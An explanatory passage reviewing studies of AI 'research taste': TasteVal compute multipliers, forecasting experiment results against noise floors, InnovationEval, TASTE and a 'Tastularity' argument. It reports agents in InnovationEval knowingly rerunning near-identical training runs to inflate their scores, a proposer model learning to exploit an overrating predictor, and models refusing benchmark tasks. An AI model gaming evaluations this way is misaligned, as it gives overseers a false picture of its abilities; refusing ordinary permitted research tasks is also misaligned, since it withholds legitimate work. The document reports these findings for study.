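These comparisons don't prove that companies would have done 2.6 times as well by following the genetics. Researchers discovered most of the links after companies had chosen the drugs, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that the benefit of choosing drugs this way in advance is still unclear. The best evidence that it would help comes from *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, in which King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested whether genetic links predicted later outcomes and found that they did for Mendelian diseases.

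Genetic evidence is also much better for comparing drug programmes than for finding a drug. In type 2 diabetes, approved drugs targeted 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence. Large studies of common variants had linked another 645 genes to the disease since 2020, but approved drugs targeted only 2 of them. Most of the others are untested, since Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have taken only 1.1% of all genetically supported pairings of a gene and a disease into human trials. Some would need a drug that increases a protein's activity, which can be harder to make than one that blocks it.

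Companies have been slow to use this knowledge. Only 4.8% of the pairings now in trials have genetic support, against 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance. When a genetic discovery led to a drug programme, the first trial came 13 years later on average.

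## Do better choices of experiment still save compute beyond expert level?

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, matched their experts' results with less than half the compute. This suggests that expert researchers are not close to a ceiling on taste, because if they were, an AI system with better taste would still need nearly as much compute as they do to reach the same result. The finding is uncertain, and it applies to small problems with a clear score.

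### The tasks and the experts

TasteVal has eight tasks involving text or images, including choosing data for a language model, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. The nine-language problem is an example they left out of the test. They also chose tasks where the best possible score is far beyond what an expert can reach, so that the test can measure models that are much better than people.

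Each attempt can last up to 120 hours, with the chip working for at most 40 of them, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using any compute. After an experiment, the Researcher sees its score on one set of data, the validation set. The final result is the score on a separate test set, which the Researcher never sees.

The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether it is working for a person or a model. One AI monitor rejects experiment descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next. This division of labour doesn't seem to hold models back, since Claude Opus 4.8 used compute about as efficiently through the Coder as when it did the whole job alone.

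The 24 human experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

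That standard is demanding for the models, because each model's figure is an average over six attempts per task. But the best of about three people is probably not the best researcher in the world. If the best researchers are far ahead of most experts, as *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* guesses, a model could far exceed this baseline and still be within the human range.

### How the compute multiplier works

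Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count all 40 hours for the attempt with the lower final score and, for the other, only the hours it took to first reach that score.

If an expert uses all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model uses all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these multipliers over a model's attempts at each task, and then over tasks, so a model that needs half the expert's compute on one task and twice as much on another averages 1.

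Comparing every model directly with the experts would measure very weak and very strong models poorly. All models that finished below an expert's first submission would get the same multiplier on that task, however weak they were. For a strong model, the multiplier would measure how quickly it passed the expert's best score but not how far it went beyond that score.

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units. For example, if a model is 1.5 times as efficient as a reference model that is twice as efficient as the experts, its multiplier is 3. They estimate the conversion rate for each task from models that can be compared with both references, and assume it is the same at every score. Since the rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, the conversion adds much uncertainty.

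A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that half as many chips would be enough in the same time. A longer attempt gives a researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments at once.

### Results

The table shows some of the 20 models Jaffe and Sherburn tested. In the last column, 0 is a deliberately weak submission made without any taste, and 1 is the best human result.

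| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best human attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
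| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Of these models, only Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly more efficient than the experts. It refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its multiplier (2.25). The intervals are wide because there are few tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

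The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest models, or changed how they used the reference models, their median estimates stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

The final scores, by contrast, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant change in that rate in December 2025.

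### Why compute savings grew faster than scores

Before December 2025, the multiplier and the final score doubled at about the same rate. Since then the multiplier has doubled nearly five times as fast. One possible reason is that progress slows within an attempt, so the last improvements take most of the compute.

Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to their final score in the first 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the last 10%. A model that scores 0.9 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25, and one that scores 1.0 in the same time has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% higher score quadruples the multiplier.

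The results in the table fit this explanation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the multiplier quadrupled and the final score rose by 140%. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier nearly quadrupled again, but the score rose by only 24%. Some of the acceleration since December 2025 could therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the curve, where a small gain in score is equivalent to a lot of extra compute, rather than from their taste improving faster.

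Either way, a laboratory that wants the last tenth of the improvement can get it in about 17 hours instead of 40 if its Researcher has a multiplier of 2.3. The value of the 23 hours saved depends on how the laboratory can use them. Spending them on the same problem might bring little further progress, but another problem may offer easier gains.

Scores could be growing slowly because no choice of experiments can take them much higher within 40 hours. Final scores would then level off while better Researchers kept reaching that level sooner. The four best models do finish close together, between 1.09 and 1.14, but the intervals around those scores are wide enough that growth could still be steady. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to think more between experiments reached 1.29 on the six tasks it attempted. This suggests that the limit is above 1.14, although the interval (1.08 to 1.61)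 doesn't rule out a limit of 1.14.

The compute multiplier also has a limit, because even a Researcher with perfect foresight has to run one experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, so if a single experiment of average length could reach the experts' final score, perfect foresight would give a multiplier of about 24 in a direct comparison. This rough estimate is about ten times what the best model has achieved.

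There is also no sign that the experts would have caught up with more time. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had stopped earlier, Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every cut-off from 10 to 40 hours.

### What the better attempts did differently

Newer models were more likely to keep making progress. After the first 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their test score, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often got a first valid submission and then did little except adjust its settings.

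More thinking also seemed to help. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. On the six tasks used for a further comparison, forcing it to keep thinking while experiments ran made it 1.38 times as efficient as the highest setting alone, though the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. In those runs it also searched the literature much more widely and wrote down predictions. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%. Still, if the experiments' results had been mostly luck, thinking harder about which to run should not have saved much compute at any setting.

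The models had worse taste than the experts in one respect, checking whether a gain was more than noise. This may have hurt their results only a little in TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately kept the noise in scoring low, but it could hurt them much more on a noisier problem. Repeating runs is a simple habit for a model to learn, so taste could still improve in this way.

To see whether the models were producing new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes.

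- Tuned submissions followed an existing recipe, perhaps with better settings.
- Composed submissions combined published methods in a way that nobody had published.
- Modified submissions changed the structure of at least one published method.
- Invented submissions had at least one structural part that didn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient tenth of attempts. Attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly produced tuned submissions, while those above it mostly produced composed ones.

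The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So beating the experts on these tasks didn't require invention, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for an invention to improve the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend could slow if further progress depends on new ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes similar behaviour in autoresearch, a project in which AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had agents try to improve a defined score. The changes that worked included adjusting an optimizer's constants and even changing the random seed. Karpathy found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

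### When nobody supplies the score

Ordinary research doesn't come with a reliable measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that gave the Researcher no validation data or scores. The Researcher knew that a hidden test existed, but not how it worked.

Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score while they worked, so the comparison is unfair to the models, and we don't know how much people's results would have fallen under the models' conditions.

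In almost every attempt, the model responded by building its own test. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble what it thought the hidden test contained. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. In the ordinary version of TasteVal, the Researcher doesn't have to choose what to measure.

Models did much worse when they had to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each started with a strong existing method for training language models and had to invent a better one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as much as in TasteVal, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO),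 a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved only 15%. The model also seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents exploited noise by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Claude Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

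InnovationEval doesn't directly contradict TasteVal. GPT-5.6 Sol was below expert level in TasteVal too, with a multiplier of 0.59, and Claude Fable 5 refused so many tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn didn't evaluate it. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which beat TasteVal's experts on average, also failed to match SDPO, even though the SDPO paper had probably been in their training data.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it, then gave up after several bad results. Claude Fable 5 fell short even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. They conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. Taste may also have played a part, since abandoning a good method after a few failures means misjudging what those failures show.

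InnovationEval covers only one invention so far, and that one succeeded, so it doesn't show how often a human team with 3,000 hours of chip time would find something as good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reached a similar result with a different method. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the people who wrote those papers graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

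### Should we call it taste?

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, so Jaffe and Sherburn call what it measures "experimental" taste. People who repeat the result don't always keep that distinction. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) describe the trend as a doubling every three months in AI's ability to direct its own research, which is a much broader ability than designing experiments for a problem someone else has chosen.

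Even the narrower name is debatable. *TastyBench* defines taste as the judgement a researcher needs when there is no "obvious way to find the right answer". TasteVal often provides an obvious way, because the Researcher can try two ideas and see which gets the better validation score. By that definition, the versions without a visible score are a better test of taste, and on those Claude Opus 5.0 was at about half the experts' level. However, the compute limit prevents a Researcher from trying everything, so it still has to judge which ideas are worth running.

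Hall and Myers found that designing studies and choosing questions can be quite separate skills. They asked 19 models for research proposals in American politics. AI models and doctoral students then compared the proposals with summaries of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. These graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every leading model released in 2026 to his. Most models still lost to Snyder when the graders judged how much the study would teach people about an important question.

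That could be a real weakness in choosing problems. But the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so it's hard to say what a model would have to do for graders to prefer its questions. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it.

Other tests of taste use human choices as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

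These two tests cover more of what people usually mean by taste, but they can't show whether a model's taste is better than a human's. A model that spotted a good idea the experts had missed would lose marks for disagreeing with them. TasteVal can detect superhuman performance because it scores the finished work, but someone has to choose the problem and define success in advance.

Jaffe and Sherburn list reasons why their figures could be wrong in either direction. Frontier research uses far more than one chip, and its results are often harder to check. The ability to choose problems may also be improving more slowly than the skills they measured. On the other hand, they made only limited efforts to draw out the models' best performance, and spent far less on each of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts than on each expert's. Laboratories may not yet be training models specifically for this kind of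 taste, so it could improve faster once they do.

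## How far are today's predictions from the noise floor?

One way to save compute in TasteVal is to predict an experiment's result accurately before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested that skill separately and compared the results with an estimate of the noise floor. Their study is probably the most direct measurement of how close AI forecasters are to that floor.

### Predicting 1,173 scores

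Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of their eight tasks. Both people and models had proposed the experiments. The forecasting model read the task, the description of one experiment, and the descriptions and validation scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. It then predicted that experiment's validation score.

Tasks are scored in different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average size of the changes between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. Suppose an attempt at the nine-language problem has produced losses of 3.50, 3.44 and 3.46. The changes are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. If a model predicts 3.42 for the next experiment and the result is 3.45, the error is 0.03 and the scaled error is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. Jaffe and Sherburn capped scaled errors at 2 so that a few very bad predictions couldn't dominate the average.

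One simple baseline, predicting that each score will equal the previous one, has an average scaled error of 0.608. Another, predicting the best score so far, has an error of 0.561. If scores kept changing by the same amount throughout an attempt, the first baseline would have an error of about 1. Scores probably change less as the attempt goes on, which would make noise a growing part of each change.

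Jaffe and Sherburn ran each of 24 experiments nine times and estimated a noise floor of 0.211, so noise alone causes an error about a fifth as large as the average earlier change.

The gap between the previous-score rule and the floor is therefore 0.397. Models have closed about half of it, so their error is about 0.41. That error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If it follows the S-shaped curve that Jaffe and Sherburn fitted to this trend, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031), leaving an error of about 0.25.

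### How firm is the halfway figure?

The true floor is higher than 0.211 because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder implements an idea. If it were 0.30, models would already have closed 64% of the gap. The percentage also depends on the starting point, and is only 43% when the gap is measured from the better of the two simple rules to the published floor.

"Half" also makes forecasters sound closer to perfect than they are. A forecaster's total error combines noise with the forecaster's own error about the true average, and independent errors add as squares:

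total² ≈ noise² + own².

With a floor of 0.211, the previous-score rule's own error, the part a forecaster could avoid, is about 0.57. For a model with a total error of 0.41, it is about 0.35. That model has closed half the gap to the floor but removed less than 40% of the avoidable error. Even with 90% of the gap closed, nearly a quarter of the avoidable error would remain. These figures are rough because they ignore the cap at 2 and assume the errors follow a bell curve, but they show that a forecaster whose total error is near the floor can still have considerable room to improve.

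The October 2030 date is weaker evidence than the halfway figure. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed both ends of their curve in advance, at the previous-score baseline and the noise floor. A curve of that shape approaches the floor whatever the data, so it can't show whether models will reach it. If computational irreducibility stopped all forecasters at an error of 0.30, the results so far could look much the same. The interval around the date also leaves out differences between tasks, because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling attempts at the same four tasks.

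TasteVal's scores have little noise by design. On a problem with noisier scores, the simple rules would already be closer to the noise floor, so forecasters would have less room to improve. The 1,173 experiments were also probably harder to predict than a random sample of possible ones, because researchers have little reason to run an experiment whose result is obvious in advance.

Forecasting error has also fallen more slowly than compute savings have grown. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, while forecasting error has fallen by 0.05 a year, only about an eighth of its current level. Better forecasts of individual scores therefore can't easily explain all of the improvement in taste. Some of it may come from proposing better experiments or drawing better conclusions from the results.

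### Half the variation in 269 ideas

Bansal and colleagues tested forecasts on eight small machine learning problems from past public competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three AI models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working programs, 269 of which gave usable results. The team asked for changes that would improve the score in half of the cases, and in the rest for changes that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith but that would probably make the score worse.

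Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing program and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. The table shows score changes in units of the standard deviation of actual score changes on the same task. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is one standard deviation larger.

| Forecaster | R² | Correct direction | Slope |
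|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so a forecaster who always predicted a worse score would have been right at most 57% of the time. All five models did better than that. But the pool deliberately included bad ideas, which made it more varied than a team's usual list of candidates, and R² is usually higher on a varied pool. The same models would probably do worse at choosing between ideas that all looked promising.

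Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. When the score improved by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a forecaster who is unsure should make moderate predictions. If a forecaster's predictions are the right size on average, the slope equals R², which is 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5. Its slope is 0.61, so its predictions are too large. Dividing R² by the slope shows that when it predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8. For the other four models, the actual improvement averages 0.6 to 0.7. A team that used these predictions without adjusting them would expect too much from the ideas it chose.

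The results also vary widely between problems. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a set of tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. The two image problems were the hardest for the best model. In one dog-breed experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that a change to the classifier's initial training would lower the score by 1.3 standard deviations, but the change raised it by one standard deviation.

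### How much of the unexplained half is noise?

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they can't rule out that noise accounts for everything Claude Opus 5.5 failed to predict, but several of their results make that unlikely.

They tested how much implementation affects results by having two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, implement the same 66 ideas separately. For 58 of the ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and 25 of these 58 pairs were identical. Even if the other 33 pairs had differed by the full quarter, and the remaining eight ideas by a whole standard deviation each, differences in implementation would account for only about 8% of the variation in results. The large differences mostly came from ideas that left choices open, such as which extra data to use, or from implementations that failed, for example by stopping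 training too early.

This also suggests that the variation missing from TasteVal's noise floor is small, at least when descriptions are as precise as TasteVal requires.

But the test with two implementers is weak evidence about how much noise the seed adds. If both programs kept the same fixed seed, it would affect both runs in the same way, so you'd expect identical scores. To measure this noise, someone would have to run the ideas again with different seeds.

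Noise can't be a large part of the results on every problem. Measured R² can't be expected to exceed the reliability of the results, so an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments suggests that noise accounts for little more than 6% of the variation there. This isn't a precise limit, because with only about 34 ideas per problem, a few extreme results can raise R² a lot. On the dog-breed problem, the low R² could reflect either noise or a poor understanding of image models.

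Thinking for longer also improved the forecasts of the three stronger models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² hardly changed for the two weaker models. The experimental results were the same at every setting, so part of what Claude Opus 5.5 failed to predict at the lowest setting must have been predictable. Some of what it fails to predict at the highest setting may be predictable too.

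More information doesn't always help, though. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when it could see the code change and a description of the data, but the description didn't help the other models. In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models each read a recent paper on language processing, proposed small experiments, and predicted whether the results would pass a threshold they had chosen. Letting them read and search more widely before predicting did not measurably improve their forecasts compared with seeing only the original paper and the experiment plans. Each condition ran only once, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

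Training on past results may improve predictions more than reading does. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained on records of machine learning programs and their outcomes predicted the results of new programs better than much larger models that had received only instructions. Scores on a given task tend to fall in a narrow range, which makes part of the prediction easy, but the trained model also beat a forecast based on each task's usual results. If a smaller model can learn from past runs to predict better, noise did not cause all of the larger models' errors.

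*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured noise directly for a different kind of prediction, namely which problems a language model gets better at solving after reinforcement learning. Largely the same problems improved across independent training runs. From this consistency, the study estimated that a forecast made in advance could be expected to correlate with the average improvement at no more than about 0.9 (an R² of about 0.8). This limit applies to an average over several runs and would be lower for a single run. The limited number of answers used to test each problem accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in a single run.

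The evidence suggests that ignorance accounts for more of the unexplained half of the variance than noise does. If the reliability of Bansal's results is 0.9, which seems plausible for problems like these, Claude Opus 5.5's true R² is about 0.54. A perfect forecaster would then gain about 36% more from a single choice than the model does.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

These tests had no human forecasters, so they don't show how much of the predictable part people already foresee. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) included people in the study they report in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on more of the benchmarks.

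Wen's team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. Most had published on the topic they judged. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote picked the winner 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search for related papers, picked the winner 64.4% of the time.

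Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60% for the best researcher on each topic. They picked the best researcher using the same pairs they used to calculate the score, so luck inflates it. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average nearly 70%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the researchers could predict the winners.

With only 45 pairs, a true accuracy of 60% would be within the margin of error, so the result doesn't show that experts have no taste. The researchers also had only written summaries and a few minutes, whereas they would normally spend days or weeks considering a project and could run a small experiment first. However, they seemed to be misled by mathematical complexity, since they often chose the more mathematical method in pairs where it had lost.

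The trained model did better on the full test of 1,585 pairs, with 77% accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training. Wen's team showed the model each pair in both orders and marked it wrong if its choice changed, so tossing a coin each time would have scored only 25%.

A check for shortcuts covered 289 features that might distinguish the methods the model preferred, such as being more specialised. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. The model therefore relied partly on such features, but still usually chose correctly when they pointed to the loser. The model also picked the winner in 63.6% of 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and existing methods. The sample is small, but the model could not have learned those results from the internet.

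Noise limits accuracy on this kind of test too. When two ideas are close, chance can make the worse one win. If true values and noise follow bell curves and results have reliability r, a perfect forecaster will pick the measured winner of a random pair with probability

½ + arcsin(√r)/π.

The highest possible accuracy is 85% with a reliability of 0.8 and 75% with a reliability of 0.5. An accuracy of 77% could therefore be close to the limit if the published results were noisy. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring at least three benchmarks for each pair and leaving out ties, but they didn't repeat any of the experiments.

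### What training on outcomes adds

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) followed up this work with 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. The forecaster had to predict which method in each pair would do better on a single benchmark, rather than across several. The paper used the same strict scoring, under which random guessing gets 25%. After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

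They also sorted the pairs by the gap between the two scores. The table gives this gap in standard deviations of the scores on the same leaderboard.

| Gap between the two methods | Trained Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 71% | 62% |
| About 2 | 86% | 61% |
| About 3 | 85% | 56% |

GPT-5 was wrong or inconsistent on 44% of the pairs with the largest gaps. Random variation is unlikely to reverse such large differences, so most of those errors must have come from a lack of knowledge. The trained model, though far smaller, made about two thirds fewer of these errors. Its errors on close pairs are harder to interpret, because those pairs are both noisier and harder to understand.

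This skill may not carry over to new research. Training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model was not always predicting later results from earlier ones. Leaderboard results also come from different laboratories, some of which may have used larger models or spent more time on tuning, and the trained model may have learned to recognise these advantages as well as good ideas. On pairs from papers published in other fields since 2024, its accuracy fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. A version that also learned to explain its choices reached 49% on those pairs and 67.5% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues.

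Forecasts can also get worse when an AI system uses them to decide what to propose. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to suggest changes to language model training. Testing all 25,600 suggestions needed for a typical training process would have taken an estimated one million-plus GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. Instead, a second language model predicted each suggestion's effect from records of real experiments, and the first model was rewarded for suggestions that the second predicted would work well.

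The first model learned to make suggestions that the second one overrated. When the records stayed fixed, the second model's predictions eventually ranked new suggestions worse than random. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the highest-rated suggestions and adding the real results to the records. With those corrections, a 27-billion-parameter model made better suggestions than GPT-6 Sol on tasks that neither had practised. In one family of tasks, its average improvement was 2.6 times as large as GPT-6 Sol's.

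An R² or a distance from the noise floor therefore describes a forecaster's accuracy on a particular set of experiments. A laboratory that relies on the forecaster will soon run different experiments, and it will tend to choose those whose results the forecaster overestimates most. The laboratory needs fresh results to keep the forecasts accurate, so better prediction can reduce the number of experiments but can't replace them all.

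### Agreement with experts is a different ceiling

Many research proposals have no score to predict, so *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic, uses researchers' opinions as the answer key. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers rating each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

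Baig and colleagues found that researchers working alone agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68% for ratings that researchers made after discussion and felt strongly confident about. For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. They say a more conventional calculation gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals.

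The 77% measures agreement between people and isn't a noise floor, although it does show how well a qualified person does on a task with some unavoidable disagreement. Researchers measure a noise floor by repeating an experiment, and nobody can beat it except by luck. Agreement depends on what people know, and they can agree and still be wrong.

The results from Wen and colleagues show how much these two measures can differ. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority vote 75.1% of the time, although that vote was right only 48.9% of the time. Their own votes counted towards the majority, so even people tossing coins would have agreed with it 69% of the time. If the majority vote had been the answer key, a perfect forecaster would have scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing and far below the average expert.

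Nobody knows how often *TASTE*'s answers are right in this sense, because no one has carried out the proposals. When a model is well below the experts' level, closer agreement with them probably reflects better judgement, but not once the model approaches or passes that level.

Current models still score well below the researchers on *TASTE*. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Part of its shortfall seems to come from misunderstanding the task. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 69%.

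Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Careful reading would remove the misreadings, and experiments could settle many of the disputes about facts, but even researchers who could predict every result would still disagree about what matters.

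## Can deeper understanding keep raising the hit rate?

Ignorance seems to cause more of today's forecasting errors than noise does, so researchers who understood machine learning better should be able to choose better experiments. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a short argument posted in an online discussion of AI progress, concludes that such researchers could eventually become many times better at this than any human. It measures taste by how much a researcher learns per experiment and argues roughly as follows.

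1. The best human researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile.
2. The causes of this gap are minor, since both groups have nearly the same brain size, genes and amount of experience.
3. A human population trillions of times larger would therefore include people with at least ten times the taste of today's best.
4. Minds that differed from human brains by up to a factor of 1,000 in size, experience and so on should do better still.
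5. With enough taste, a researcher could work out the next design from experiments that people have already run.

The author would be surprised if the improvement in the fourth step were only tenfold. That would mean human brains happen to be close to the limit of research taste, even though evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of possible designs. If each doubling of taste also came sooner than the last, the result would be the "Tastularity" of the title, which AI takeoff modellers call a taste-only singularity.

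The third step depends on extrapolating far beyond anyone we have observed. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers and the logarithm of their taste follows a bell curve. The best will typically be 3.24 standard deviations above average, and someone at the 90th percentile will be 1.28 above. If the best has ten times as much taste as the researcher at the 90th percentile, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 3.2. In a population a trillion times larger, the best researcher would be about 8 standard deviations above average and have roughly 270 times the taste of the best researcher in the original 1,000.

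But a sample of 1,000 can't show whether the curve keeps its shape that far out. If there were a ceiling at the level of the best researchers, we'd expect several of them to bunch just below it. A hard ceiling at three or even 300 times their level wouldn't be visible in the sample. A lack of bunching would therefore be evidence against a ceiling at the human level, which the ceiling argument depends on, but it wouldn't show how much higher the ceiling is.

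### What the differences between researchers show

Nobody has measured the tenfold gap. People usually infer such gaps from researchers' achievements, pay or fame, all of which can exaggerate differences in taste.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that star researchers at leading laboratories earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher. A small difference in ability could explain a large difference in pay if the best person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace them. For example, Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 metres by only 0.12 seconds but received far more attention than the runner-up.

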